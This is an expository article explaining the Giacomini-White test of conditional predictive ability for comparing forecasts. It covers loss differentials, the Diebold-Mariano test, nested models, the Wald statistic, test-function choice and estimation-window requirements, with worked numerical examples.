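# The Giacomini-White test of conditional predictive ability and how to read its p-value tables

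## Comparing two forecasts by their losses

The Giacomini-White test compares two forecasts of the same quantity. It checks whether the information available at the time of forecasting helps to predict which one will be more accurate. Giacomini and White proposed it in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2003), and *Econometrica* published the final version in 2006. Researchers who forecast inflation, financial returns or electricity prices use the test to choose between models. With many models, they often run it on every pair and show the p-values in a table or heat map. The test extends the simpler Diebold-Mariano test of 1995.

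### Errors, losses and the loss differential

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If a forecaster expects an electricity price of 55 euros and the market settles at 61, the error is 6. A loss function converts the error into a loss, a number that measures how bad the forecast was. Squared loss multiplies the error by itself, so an error of 6 gives a loss of 36, the same as 36 errors of 1. Absolute loss drops the sign, so an error of 6 gives a loss of 6, the same as six errors of 1.

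Quantile and density forecasts need different losses from single best guesses. A quantile forecast gives a level that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability, such as the daily return that a portfolio should fall below on only 5% of days. For a quantile level $\tau$, a forecast $q$ and an outcome $y$, the quantile loss is $\tau(y-q)$ if the outcome is above the forecast and $(1-\tau)(q-y)$ if it is below. At the 5% level, the loss is 0.95 for an outcome one point below the forecast and 0.05 for an outcome one point above it. A density forecast gives a whole probability distribution. Its usual loss is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain has a loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. The documentation of scoringutils, a software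 package for evaluating forecasts, includes an example in which this score penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence.

The loss differential is the loss of the first forecast minus the loss of the second in the same period:

$$d_t = L_{1,t} - L_{2,t}.$$

It is positive when the first forecast did worse. The invented prices below show the calculation for five periods.

| Period | Outcome | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Error 1 | Error 2 | Differential, squared loss | Differential, absolute loss |
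|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 49 | 52 | 1 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | 52 | 53 | 50 | −1 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 61 | 55 | 58 | 6 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| 4 | 55 | 54 | 57 | 1 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| 5 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Mean | | | | | | 2.8 | −0.4 |

Forecast 1 was closer in four of the five periods but missed the price spike in period 3. Squared loss gives that miss so much weight that forecast 2 has the lower average loss, 5.0 against 7.8. Under absolute loss, forecast 1 has the lower average, 1.8 against 2.2. Neither ranking is more correct. A researcher has to choose the loss that reflects how much errors of different sizes harm the user, and should do so before seeing which forecast ranks first under it.

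### Forecasts made out of sample

A model usually fits the data used to estimate it better than it predicts new data, because estimation also picks up chance features of the sample. Judging models on periods not used to estimate them avoids this problem. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, describe the standard exercise. Given 100 months of data, a researcher might estimate both models on months 1 to 60, forecast month 61, move forward a month, forecast month 62, and continue until there are 40 forecasts to compare with outcomes. Researchers write $R$ for the size of the first estimation sample, here 60, and $P$ for the number of forecasts, here 40. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, explains that the starting point is moved because an outlier or a sudden shift in level can let a poor model beat a better one in a single trial.

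The researcher must decide which data to use to estimate the parameters for each forecast. An expanding window keeps all past data, so the forecast for month 100 uses months 1 to 99. A rolling window drops the oldest month each time it adds a new one, so a 60-month window uses months 40 to 99 for the same forecast. Under the fixed scheme, the researcher estimates the parameters once, on months 1 to 60, and uses them for every forecast. Econometricians often call an expanding window "recursive". In the software package tscv, "fixed window" refers to a rolling window, not to the fixed scheme.

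A larger $R$ gives better parameter estimates, and a larger $P$ gives more evidence about accuracy. In their survey, Clark and McCracken found little advice on where to split a sample. The ratio $P/R$ ranged from 0.05 to 10 in the applied work they reviewed, and equal splits were fairly common.

### Hypotheses and errors of testing

Suppose a survey of forecasters predicts inflation with a mean squared error of 1.80, and a forecast extracted from bond prices has an error of 1.92. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, uses this example to point out that one of the two must have the lower error in any sample, even if they are equally accurate in the long run. The survey's lower error could therefore reflect either greater accuracy or chance.

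The null hypothesis, the claim being tested, is that the two forecasts have the same expected loss. The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as far from it as the one observed. Researchers reject the null when the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, commonly 0.05. Because the calculation assumes that the null is true, a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the null has a 3% chance of being true.

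A two-sided test counts a departure in either direction as evidence against the null. It suits comparisons in which neither forecast has a special status, which is why *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses it. A one-sided test counts departures in only one direction. epftoolbox's *Diebold-Mariano test*, a documentation page for a library of electricity price forecasting tools, uses the null that forecast A's average loss is no larger than forecast B's. A small p-value is then evidence that B has the lower average loss. A p-value near 1 is not evidence that the forecasts are equally accurate, because it occurs when A did much better than B.

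The size of a test is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis, and its power is how often it rejects a false one. A test run at the 5% level should have a size of 5%. If its size is actually 15%, then 15% of comparisons between equally good forecasts will produce a spurious winner. A test with low power will often miss real differences.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, wanted a test that would work for almost any loss function, including asymmetric ones, and for forecast errors that are correlated over time and with each other. Their statistic, in the journal version of 1995, is the mean loss differential divided by its standard error:

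$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 / P}}, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=1}^{P} d_t .$$

If the null hypothesis $E(d_t)=0$ is true and $P$ is large, the statistic follows a standard normal distribution. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null when the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This null hypothesis, called equal unconditional predictive ability, concerns only the average loss difference. It holds, for example, when one forecast has a smaller loss than the other every winter and a larger loss by the same margin every summer.

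For the squared-loss column in the table, the mean differential is 2.8 and the standard deviation is 12.1. Dividing 12.1 by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 5.4. The statistic is therefore 2.8/5.4, or 0.52, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.6. Five periods are far too few for the normal approximation, but the arithmetic is the same for five hundred. The large differential in period 3 raises both the mean and the standard error, so a lead that depends on one period does not produce a large statistic.

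That calculation treats the five differentials as unrelated, and in practice they often are not. Twelve-month forecasts made every month overlap, so a single surprise such as an oil shock spoils many of them in a row. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a study of Canadian unemployment and inflation, adjusts its tests for exactly this. Forecasts that fail to use all the available information can also produce errors that persist. When neighbouring differentials resemble each other, 100 of them hold less information than 100 independent ones, and the ordinary standard error is too small. The test therefore needs the long-run variance, which adds the covariances between periods to the variance within a period:

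$$\sigma^2 = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\gamma_j ,$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differentials $j$ periods apart. Take 100 forecasts with a mean differential of 0.30 and a variance of 2.25. Without serial correlation the standard error is 0.15, the statistic is 2.0 and the p-value is 0.046. If adjacent differentials have a covariance of 0.9 and those further apart have none, the long-run variance is 2.25 + 1.8 = 4.05. The standard error rises to 0.20, the statistic falls to 1.49, and the p-value becomes 0.14.

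The hard part of the test is estimating the long-run variance. For a forecast $h$ periods ahead, the 1995 recommendation was to include covariances up to $h-1$ periods apart, because the errors of an optimal forecast are correlated no further than that. Real forecasts are seldom optimal, and the choice of estimator can affect the result. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, compared 40 quarters of current-quarter forecasts of US output growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a forecast of no change. The original Diebold-Mariano statistic was 2.79, which clearly rejects equal accuracy in the survey's favour. A version that includes covariances at a few more lags gave 2.24, still above the critical value of 1.96. A third version, which includes even more lags and raises the critical value to allow for noise in the variance estimate, gave 2.26 but did not reject, because its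 critical value for 40 observations is about 2.64.

Shin and Schor's simulations support the more cautious answer. With 75 forecasts made twelve periods ahead, the original test rejected a true null in 16% of samples at the nominal 5% level, and the version with the higher threshold rejected it in about 5%. Shin and Schor also measured power, after adjusting the critical values so that every test had a size of exactly 5%. For one-step forecasts that truly differed in accuracy, the original test detected the difference in about 9% of samples with 75 forecasts and in 75% of samples with 1,000.

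Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not prove that two forecasts are equally accurate. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares two groups of neural networks with the naive forecast that tomorrow's S&P 500 index will equal today's. Over 966 trading days, the test statistics were 1.35 and 1.15. Both favoured the naive forecast, but neither reached the critical value of 1.96. The paper rightly attributes this to a lack of power and does not call the methods equally accurate.

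### True parameters or estimated ones

The Diebold-Mariano test takes the forecast errors as given. They may come from a survey, a market or a person's judgement, and the test requires only that the loss differential have a mean and covariances that stay constant over time. Diebold has since insisted that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models. Most researchers still use it on models. Because a model's forecast depends on parameters that researchers can only estimate, they then have to say which version of the model they are judging.

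West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, developed the theory for judging models at their true parameter values, which are the values the estimates would converge to with unlimited data. Because the forecasts use estimated parameters, the test has to allow for estimation error. The variance of the average loss differential therefore has three parts: the long-run variance that would apply if the parameters were known, the variance due to estimating them, and the covariance between the two sources of error. The weight on the second part depends on the estimation window. With $P = R$, it is 0.61 for an expanding window, 0.67 for a rolling window and 1 for the fixed scheme, where the error in a single estimate affects every forecast.

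The extra terms vanish, and the plain Diebold-Mariano calculation is valid, when $P$ is very small relative to $R$, because the error in the parameter estimates is then small compared with the other sources of error. This also happens when a researcher estimates two non-nested models by least squares and compares them by squared loss. Least squares minimizes squared error, and expected squared loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so small errors in the parameters barely change it.

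The theory fails when the models are nested. Suppose model 1 predicts inflation from its own past and model 2 adds unemployment. If unemployment has no predictive value, its true coefficient is zero, and the two models give identical forecasts at the true parameter values. The loss differential is then zero in every period, so its variance is also zero and the test statistic becomes zero divided by zero.

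With estimated parameters the statistic is computable, but the normal distribution no longer describes it. Writing $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ for the two forecasts and $e_1$ and $e_2$ for their errors, Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, start from the identity

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = -2e_1(\hat y_1 - \hat y_2) - (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)^2 .$$

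If the extra variable is useless, the first term on the right should average roughly zero. The squared term can only lower the differential. It arises because model 2 estimates a coefficient that should be zero, and it makes the smaller model look better even though the null hypothesis is true. In 48 sets of simulations of one-sided tests at the 10% level, the median size was below 1%. A test that rejects so rarely will also miss many larger models that do help. Clark and West add the squared term back before testing. Clark and McCracken instead derive the non-standard distributions that apply and obtain critical values by simulation.

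A forecaster has to use estimated parameters and may not care about their true values. Suppose a predictor has a variance of 1 and a true coefficient of 0.1, and the unpredictable part of the outcome also has a variance of 1. Leaving the predictor out adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected squared error. Estimating its coefficient from 50 observations adds about 1/50, or 0.02, so the smaller model forecasts better even though it omits a relevant predictor. With 500 observations, estimation adds only about 0.002, and the larger model forecasts better. This is why Giacomini and White compare forecasting methods, each made up of a model, its estimation procedure and its window of data.

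An average loss can hide a pattern that matters to the user. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that when the expected loss differential changes over time, the Diebold-Mariano variance estimate includes the change as noise and becomes too large, so the test can lose power to detect a difference even in the average. The electricity example from epftoolbox has a more useful pattern, in which the better models depend on the hour of the day. Over two years of Nordic prices, a group of neural networks beat a group of linear models with a joint one-sided p-value of 0.003. The neural networks were significantly better at the 5% level in 14 of the 24 hours. In the first two hours of the day, the p-values exceeded 0.997, so a test in the opposite direction would have favoured the linear models with p-values below 0.003.

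A trader has to decide which forecast to use now, given the information set, which is everything known when the forecast is made. This includes the hour of delivery, the latest prices and the recent errors of both forecasts. A trader who looked only at average loss would ignore this information and use the neural networks at every hour.

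## How the Giacomini-White test is computed

A researcher can use the Giacomini-White test to check whether variables known at the time of forecasting help to predict which forecast will have the smaller loss. The researcher multiplies each loss differential by these variables, averages the products and measures how far the averages are from zero.

### The conditional null hypothesis

Suppose a researcher makes both forecasts for period $t+1$ in period $t$, and write $\mathcal F_t$ for the information set in period $t$. The null hypothesis of equal conditional predictive ability is

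$$H_0:\; E[d_{t+1}\mid \mathcal F_t]=0 \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where the vertical bar means "given". If this is true, a forecaster who knows everything in the information set still expects the two losses to be equal, in every period.

A series with this property is a martingale difference, meaning that its expected next value is zero whatever has happened so far. The winnings from bets on a fair coin are an example. Even if a gambler changes the stake after each win or loss, the expected winnings on the next toss are zero. The size of the next win or loss may be easy to predict because it depends on the stake, but its direction is unpredictable. Similarly, a loss differential can be a martingale difference even if large differentials, of either sign, tend to follow large ones.

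If the expected differential is zero in every situation, it is also zero on average, so equal conditional predictive ability implies equal unconditional predictive ability, but not the reverse. If one forecast is more accurate every winter and less accurate by the same margin every summer, the unconditional null is true, but the conditional null is false because the forecaster knows the season.

The 2003 draft of the paper conditions on everything known in period $t$. Zhu and Timmermann (2020) point out in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* that the published 2006 version also lets the researcher condition on a different information set, $\mathcal G_t$, with the full set as the leading case. With an empty information set, the hypothesis is again that the two forecasts have the same expected loss on average.

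### Turning the null into averages

An information set contains far too much to check directly. Giacomini and White instead choose a few variables from it and collect them in a vector $h_t$, which they call the test function. Because $h_t$ is known in period $t$, it can move outside the conditional expectation:

$$E[h_t d_{t+1}] = E\big[h_t\,E[d_{t+1}\mid \mathcal F_t]\big] = E[h_t\cdot 0]=0 .$$

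The null therefore implies that the product of the differential and any known variable has a mean of zero. Econometricians call this a moment condition, and it can be tested with a sample. The vector $Z_{t+1}=h_t d_{t+1}$ contains the products for the $q$ variables in $h_t$, each of which supplies one moment condition.

A common test function consists of the constant 1 and the latest known differential. The squared-loss differentials from the five invented electricity prices in the previous section were −3, −3, 27, −3 and −4. The first period has no earlier differential, so the test can use only the other four.

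| Period | Constant | Previous differential | Differential | Product with constant | Product with previous differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | 27 | 27 | −81 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | −3 | −3 | −81 |
| 5 | 1 | −3 | −4 | −4 | 12 |
| Mean | | | | 4.25 | −35.25 |

The mean product with the constant is the mean differential. The mean product with the previous differential is positive if the forecast that did worse in one period tends to do worse again in the next, and negative if it tends to do better. Here it is negative because of the price spike in period 3, which affects two of the four products.

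A recession indicator, equal to 1 in a recession and 0 otherwise, gives moment conditions that are easier to interpret. The mean of the indicator times the loss differential equals the share of periods in recession times the mean differential in those periods, so it is zero when the mean differential in recessions is zero. If the overall mean is also zero, the mean differential in expansions must be zero too. A test with a constant and a recession indicator is therefore a joint test of equal accuracy in recessions and in expansions.

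### The Wald statistic

With $n$ usable forecasts, the test statistic is

$$T = n\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z,\qquad \bar Z=\frac1n\sum_t Z_{t+1},\qquad \hat\Omega=\frac1n\sum_t Z_{t+1}Z_{t+1}' .$$

This is a Wald statistic, which measures how far a set of estimates are from their values under the null, relative to their sampling variability. For a single variable, it is the square of an ordinary t-statistic. For several variables, the matrix $\hat\Omega$ also accounts for correlation between the products, which avoids counting the same evidence twice.

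Unlike the long-run variance in the Diebold-Mariano test, $\hat\Omega$ includes no covariances between periods, because under the null they are zero. In period $t$, every earlier product is already known, so the expected value of the next product times an earlier one is zero, by the same argument that produced the moment conditions. The researcher therefore does not have to choose how many lags to include.

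If the null is true and $n$ is large, $\sqrt n\,\bar Z$ is approximately normal with covariance matrix $\Omega$. Multiplying it by $\Omega^{-1/2}$ gives $q$ independent standard normal variables, and $T$ is approximately the sum of their squares, which has a chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom. At the 5% level, the test rejects the null when $T$ exceeds 3.84 for $q=1$, 5.99 for $q=2$ or 7.81 for $q=3$.

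This result requires dependence between distant periods to fade, although the distribution of the data may change over time. The products must have finite variance, and the estimation window must have a limited length. Finally, $\Omega$ must be invertible, which rules out redundant variables. A researcher who includes a constant, a recession indicator and an expansion indicator cannot compute the statistic, because the two indicators always add to the constant.

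$T$ stays the same if the units of a variable change, or if an expansion indicator replaces the recession indicator while the constant stays in. With a constant and the lagged differential, exchanging the two forecasts changes only the sign of the first mean and also leaves $T$ the same. The p-value therefore does not show which forecast is better. To find that out, a researcher has to look at the means or at the regression behind the decision rule described below.

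### A worked example

Take 250 usable one-step forecasts from each of two methods, and let the test function be a constant and the lagged differential. Suppose the products have these means and this matrix:

$$\bar Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.10\\0.30\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\Omega=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Forecast 1 has an average loss 0.10 higher than forecast 2. The second mean is positive, so a forecast that has just done worse tends to do worse again. Inverting the matrix and multiplying out gives

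$$T=250\times\frac{4(0.10)^2-2(0.2)(0.10)(0.30)+1(0.30)^2}{1\times4-0.2^2}=250\times\frac{0.118}{3.96}\approx7.45 .$$

With two degrees of freedom the p-value is $e^{-T/2}$, or about 0.024. The test rejects equal conditional predictive ability at the 5% level.

With the constant alone, the t-statistic is $0.10/\sqrt{1/250}=1.58$ and the p-value is about 0.11, so the test does not reject. The lagged differential supplies most of the evidence, with a t-statistic of $0.30/\sqrt{4/250}=2.37$ and a p-value of 0.018. The squares of the two t-statistics add up to 8.1, a little more than the joint statistic of 7.45, because the two products are positively correlated and their evidence partly overlaps.

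The test with only a constant has the same numerator as the Diebold-Mariano test but a different denominator. The t-statistic of 1.58 relies on the martingale property and omits covariances between periods. Omitting them is a mistake when testing whether the forecasts are equally accurate on average if the differentials are autocorrelated, as they seem to be here. The mean product of neighbouring differentials is 0.30, which implies a covariance of about 0.29. Adding this twice to the variance of 0.99 gives a long-run variance of 1.57, which lowers the t-statistic to 1.26 and raises the p-value to 0.21. To test for equal average accuracy, Borup and Thyrsgaard (2017), in *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods*, therefore use a different variance estimator, in which the number of lags grows with the sample.

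A researcher who reports "the Giacomini-White test" should therefore say which hypothesis they tested, because software can obscure the difference. For example, the function `gw_test` in the Python package macroforecast takes two series of losses and no conditioning variables, and computes a Diebold-Mariano-type statistic.

### Two regression shortcuts

The statistic $T$ can be computed with an ordinary regression package. In the first of two methods that Giacomini and White give, the researcher regresses the number 1 on the products $Z_{t+1}$, with no intercept, and multiplies the $R^2$ by $n$. The result equals $T$ exactly, provided the $R^2$ is the uncentred version, which measures the share of the sum of squares that the regression explains, without first subtracting the mean. The regression explains nothing when the products all average zero, and it can explain much more when their means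 are far from zero relative to their variability. In the worked example, the $R^2$ is 0.0298 and $n$ is 250, so $T$ is 7.45.

Because an $R^2$ cannot exceed 1, $T$ cannot exceed $n$. The electricity table has four usable periods and gives a $T$ of 1.53. Its $T$ could not have exceeded 4, so a test with two variables and a critical value of 5.99 could never have rejected the null. The limit hardly matters with hundreds of forecasts. In the worked example, subtracting the squared means when estimating the variance would raise $T$ only from 7.45 to 7.68.

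The second shortcut is a regression of the differential $d_{t+1}$ on the test function $h_t$. The statistic is again $n$ times the uncentred $R^2$, with the same critical values. This looks more natural, since it directly measures how well the known variables predict the differential. But it needs an extra assumption, conditional homoskedasticity:

$$E[d_{t+1}^2\mid\mathcal F_t]=\sigma^2\quad\text{for every } t .$$

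Under this assumption, nothing known in advance helps predict the size of the next differential. Giacomini and White expect the second form to be more accurate in finite samples when the assumption is reasonable. The fair-coin gambler who varies the stake violates it. Many pairs of forecasts also violate it, because their errors tend to be larger in turbulent periods than in calm ones.

The worked example badly violates the assumption of homoskedasticity. Suppose that the lagged differential has a mean of 0.10 and a mean square of 1. Under homoskedasticity, the lower right entry of $\hat\Omega$, which is the mean of $d_t^2 d_{t+1}^2$, would then be about 1. It is 4, so large differentials tend to follow large ones. The second shortcut ignores this and gives a statistic of about 23.7, with a p-value of roughly 0.000007 instead of 0.024. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence,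 Size, and Power* (McCracken, 2020) reports a simulation in which a 5% test that made no allowance for changing variance rejected a true null in 16% to 19% of samples. The first shortcut is just as easy and does not assume homoskedasticity.

Fossati (2017), in *Testing for State-Dependent Predictive Ability*, describes the test as a regression of the differential on the test function, followed by a test of whether all the coefficients, including the intercept, are zero. With a covariance matrix that is robust to heteroskedasticity, this is nearly the same test. It gives exactly $T$ if the covariance matrix uses the squared differentials instead of the squared residuals. The default joint test in many packages leaves out the intercept and would miss a constant difference in accuracy, so the researcher has to add it to the test explicitly.

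### Forecasts several periods ahead

For a forecast $\tau$ periods ahead, the null becomes $E[d_{t+\tau}\mid\mathcal F_t]=0$. Neighbouring products can now be correlated even if the null is true, because the forecasts overlap. Once $\tau$ periods have passed, the outcome for the first forecast is known, and under the null it no longer helps to predict the differential for a new one. The products can therefore be correlated at up to $\tau-1$ lags, or eleven for monthly forecasts a year ahead, and the covariance matrix has to include those lags:

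$$\tilde\Omega=\hat\Gamma_0+\sum_{j=1}^{\tau-1}w_{j}\,(\hat\Gamma_j+\hat\Gamma_j'),\qquad \hat\Gamma_j=\frac1n\sum_t Z_{t+\tau}Z_{t+\tau-j}' .$$

The rest of the calculation stays the same. The statistic is $n\bar Z'\tilde\Omega^{-1}\bar Z$, and the critical values come from the chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom.

The researcher has to choose the weights $w_j$. Setting them all to 1 follows the theory most directly, but in a small sample it can produce an invalid covariance matrix and even a negative test statistic. The widely used Newey-West weights avoid this by shrinking as the lag grows. The choice can change whether the test rejects at the 5% level. Suppose the forecasts in the worked example were for two periods ahead, the means and $\hat\Gamma_0$ were unchanged, and the products had first-lag covariances of 0.25 and 1, with no covariance between different products.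 A weight of 1 gives a $T$ of 5.1 and a p-value of 0.078. The Newey-West weight for a single lag is one half, which gives a $T$ of 6.1 and a p-value of 0.048.

Giacomini and White require weights that approach 1 as the sample grows. With a single lag, the Newey-West weight is always one half, so the number of lags has to rise with the number of forecasts. McCracken sets the bandwidth, which determines how quickly the weights shrink, to the whole-number part of $4(P/100)^{2/9}$ plus 1. This gives 5 for 250 forecasts, which is well short of the eleven lags at which the null allows correlation when forecasting twelve months ahead.

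The lagged differential must also be one that was already known when the forecast was made. In January 2025, the latest known differential for a twelve-month forecast belongs to the forecast made in January 2024. The differential for the forecast made in December 2024 will not be known until December 2025. Shifting the series by only one row therefore puts future information into the test function, and the moment conditions no longer follow from the null. Using the correct lag removes $\tau$ observations from the start of the sample.

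For example, *Replicating Giacomini & White (2006)*, from the R package forecastdom, compares the average inflation forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a forecast of no change, at horizons from zero to four quarters. The package's test function takes only the two series of errors and has no setting for the horizon, so the results for the longest horizons use the one-step variance and a lagged differential that was not yet known when the forecasts were made. The one-quarter comparison is easier to defend.

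### Choosing the test function

The null concerns the whole information set, but the test has power only against patterns related to the variables in $h_t$. With only a constant in $h_t$, the test can detect a difference in average loss. Adding the lagged loss differential lets it detect a lead that persists or alternates, and adding a recession indicator lets it detect a difference between phases of the business cycle.

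The choice of test function changes the result of the one-quarter comparison in forecastdom. Over 176 quarters, the mean squared error was 4.91 for the survey and 5.57 for the no-change forecast. With a constant and the lagged differential, $T$ was 1.2 (p = 0.547). With a constant and lagged inflation, $T$ was 10.7 (p = 0.005). Both tests used the same forecasts and loss function, so the lagged differential was little help in predicting which forecast would do better, while lagged inflation was informative. The article's claim that its conclusion is the same for every test function is wrong, because the second test rejects the null at the 5% level.

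Fossati gives a simulated example in which a business-cycle indicator is the right choice. It uses the actual dates of US recessions and compares two forecasts of an artificial series over 124 quarters. One forecast is always zero, and the other uses a noisy recession signal, which helps in recessions but adds error in expansions. The average loss difference was close to zero, and a test of the average did not reject equal accuracy. When Fossati tested the two phases separately, the forecast with the signal was significantly better in recessions and significantly worse in expansions.

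A trader or central bank could use this result only if it knew the phase of the cycle at the time. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research sets the official US recession dates and announces them long after the event. In December 2008, it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. A test using those dates can describe the past, but it does not show that anyone could have chosen the better forecast, because the recession indicator was not in the information set. A test using an indicator available at the time, such as the latest unemployment figure or the gap between long and short interest rates, would show whether they could have. When the states are unobserved, Fossati estimates them from the loss differentials, with a model that switches between two means. This can reveal that relative accuracy changes, but it does not use a variable that would have warned the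 forecaster in advance.

Other variables are worth considering too. In *Predicting relative forecasting performance*, Granziera and Sekhposyan (2019) compared forecasts of US industrial production and inflation with simple benchmarks, and found that business-cycle indicators, financial conditions, uncertainty and past relative performance helped predict which forecast would do better. An electricity trader might add the hour of delivery or expected wind power.

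Leaving out a relevant variable can make the test miss a large and predictable difference. In the worked example, a researcher who used only the constant would have obtained a p-value of 0.11 and might not have tested further. If the differential is related to the state of the economy but unrelated to every variable in $h_t$, the moment conditions hold and the test may have no power, however large the sample.

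Adding every available variable is a poor remedy because each one raises the critical value, and a useless variable adds about 1 to $T$ on average. If a researcher added three useless variables to the worked example and $T$ rose by 3, to 10.45, the p-value with five degrees of freedom would be 0.063 instead of 0.024. The test would no longer reject at the 5% level, even though the evidence in the lagged differential was unchanged. Extra variables also mean more entries to estimate in the covariance matrix, which has 3 distinct entries for two variables, 15 for five and 55 for ten.

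Giacomini and White mention methods by Bierens and by Stinchcombe and White that search over a family of functions and can in principle detect any departure from the null. Most applied researchers use a small $h_t$ instead. They should choose it before looking at the results, because someone who tries ten test functions and reports the smallest p-value has a much higher chance of a false rejection than the stated 5%.

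### The two-step decision rule

A rejection means that the variables in $h_t$ helped to predict the loss differential in the past. They may therefore help to choose a forecast for the next period. Giacomini and White propose a rule with two steps:

1. Test equal conditional predictive ability. If the test rejects, regress the past differentials $d_{t+\tau}$ on $h_t$ and keep the estimated coefficients $\hat\alpha$.
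2. Multiply the coefficients by the latest values of the variables, $h_T$ (here the subscript $T$ is the current period, not the test statistic). The result, $h_T'\hat\alpha$, is the predicted next differential. Use forecast 2 if it is above a threshold $c$ and forecast 1 if it is below.

The usual threshold is zero, because a positive differential means that forecast 1 has the larger loss. A company that already uses forecast 1 might, for example, set a higher threshold so that it switches to forecast 2 only if the predicted saving exceeds the cost of switching.

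In the worked example, the lagged differential has a mean of 0.10 and a mean square of 1, and the least squares coefficients are

$$\hat\alpha=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.10\\0.10&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.10\\0.30\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.07\\0.29\end{pmatrix}.$$

The predicted differential is therefore about 0.07 plus 0.29 times the last one. If the last differential was 1, the prediction is 0.36 and the rule selects forecast 2. If it was −1, the prediction is −0.22 and the rule selects forecast 1. The rule switches to forecast 1 when the last differential is below about −0.24. Because forecast 2 has the lower average loss, the rule still selects it when the two losses were equal last time, or when forecast 2's loss was slightly higher.

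The rule will still often be wrong, because the regression's uncentred $R^2$ is only 0.095, which leaves more than nine tenths of the variation in the differential unexplained. The p-value of 0.024 is evidence of some predictability, but it doesn't measure how much a user would gain by switching. The coefficients also come from the same forecasts that led to the rejection, which tends to make the pattern look stronger than it is. To find out whether the rule is worth using, a researcher should estimate it on one part of the forecasts and compare its losses on a later part with those of each forecasting method alone.

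Even when the test rejects, the rule may select the same method in every period. Giacomini and White compared one-month-ahead forecasts of US industrial production from 1972 to 1998. One method, Bayesian shrinkage, used a large set of predictors and pulled their coefficients towards zero. The other predicted production only from its own past. The predicted differential varied from month to month but always favoured shrinkage, so the rule would have selected it throughout. Plotting the predicted differentials makes such cases easy to recognise, and the share of periods in which the rule selects each method is a convenient summary to print beside a p-value.

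## Why the test calls for a window of limited length

The chi-squared distribution of the test statistic is an approximation that improves as the number of forecasts grows. Giacomini and White derive it by letting the number of forecasts, $n$, go to infinity while the estimation window, $m$, stays below a fixed maximum. A researcher with 60-month windows and 200 forecasts would imagine making 2,000 forecasts, then 20,000, each from only 60 months of data. The parameter estimates do not become more precise as the number of forecasts grows. In West's theory, the estimation sample also grows, so the estimates converge to the true parameter values.

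### Estimation error that does not fade

A small example shows what the limit on the window does. The outcome in each period is a constant mean $\mu$ plus an independent, normally distributed shock with a variance of 1. Forecast 1 is always zero. Forecast 2 is $\bar y_t$, the average of the last $m$ outcomes. The models are nested, because model 1 is model 2 with $\mu$ set to zero. McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence*, uses this pair for most of his results. Under squared loss,

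$$d_{t+1}=y_{t+1}^2-(y_{t+1}-\bar y_t)^2=2y_{t+1}\bar y_t-\bar y_t^2,\qquad E[d_{t+1}]=\mu^2-\frac1m .$$

Ignoring the mean adds $\mu^2$ to the expected loss, and estimating it adds $1/m$.

If $\mu$ is zero, the loss differential at the true parameter value has no variance, which is the usual problem with nested models. But the average over a window of 25 periods still varies around zero, with a variance of 0.04. The loss differential then has a mean of −0.04 and a variance of about 0.16, and both stay the same from the first forecast to the ten-thousandth. The variance in the test statistic's denominator is therefore positive, so Giacomini and White can treat nested and non-nested models alike.

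The limit on the window also changes which forecasts count as equally accurate. At the true parameter values, the two forecasts tie when $\mu=0$. With 25-period windows, the zero forecast is better when $\mu=0$, and the two tie at $\mu=0.2$, where ignoring the mean adds 0.04 to the expected squared error and so does estimating it.

A limited window does not guarantee a positive variance. Two methods that select their own predictors might choose the same model in almost every period and so produce identical forecasts. This is another reason the theorem requires $\Omega$ to be invertible.

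### Why an expanding window does not qualify

With an expanding window, forecast 2 is the average of all $t$ past outcomes. If $\mu$ is zero, the variance of the differential is about $4/t$, which is 0.16 after 25 periods and 0.0016 after 2,500. The variance goes to zero as $t$ grows, and the t-statistic does not converge to a normal distribution.

If $\mu$ is 0.2, the variance stays positive, but the expected differential changes as the window grows. The forecasts tie when the average uses 25 outcomes, but the average has an advantage of 0.03 when it uses 100, because most of the estimation error that produced the tie is gone. The two forecasts therefore cannot be equally accurate in every period. Giacomini and White say explicitly that their theorem rules out expanding windows.

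Many forecasters still use expanding windows. Minchul Shin (2019), in a discussion of McCracken's work, looked at 50 recent articles in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Of the 20 that reported Diebold-Mariano-type tests, 11 used expanding windows, 8 used rolling windows and 1 used the fixed scheme. Kunst (2018) studies forecasting contests over expanding samples and includes the Giacomini-White test because it remains valid for nested models. But that validity depends on a window of limited length, and an expanding sample keeps growing.

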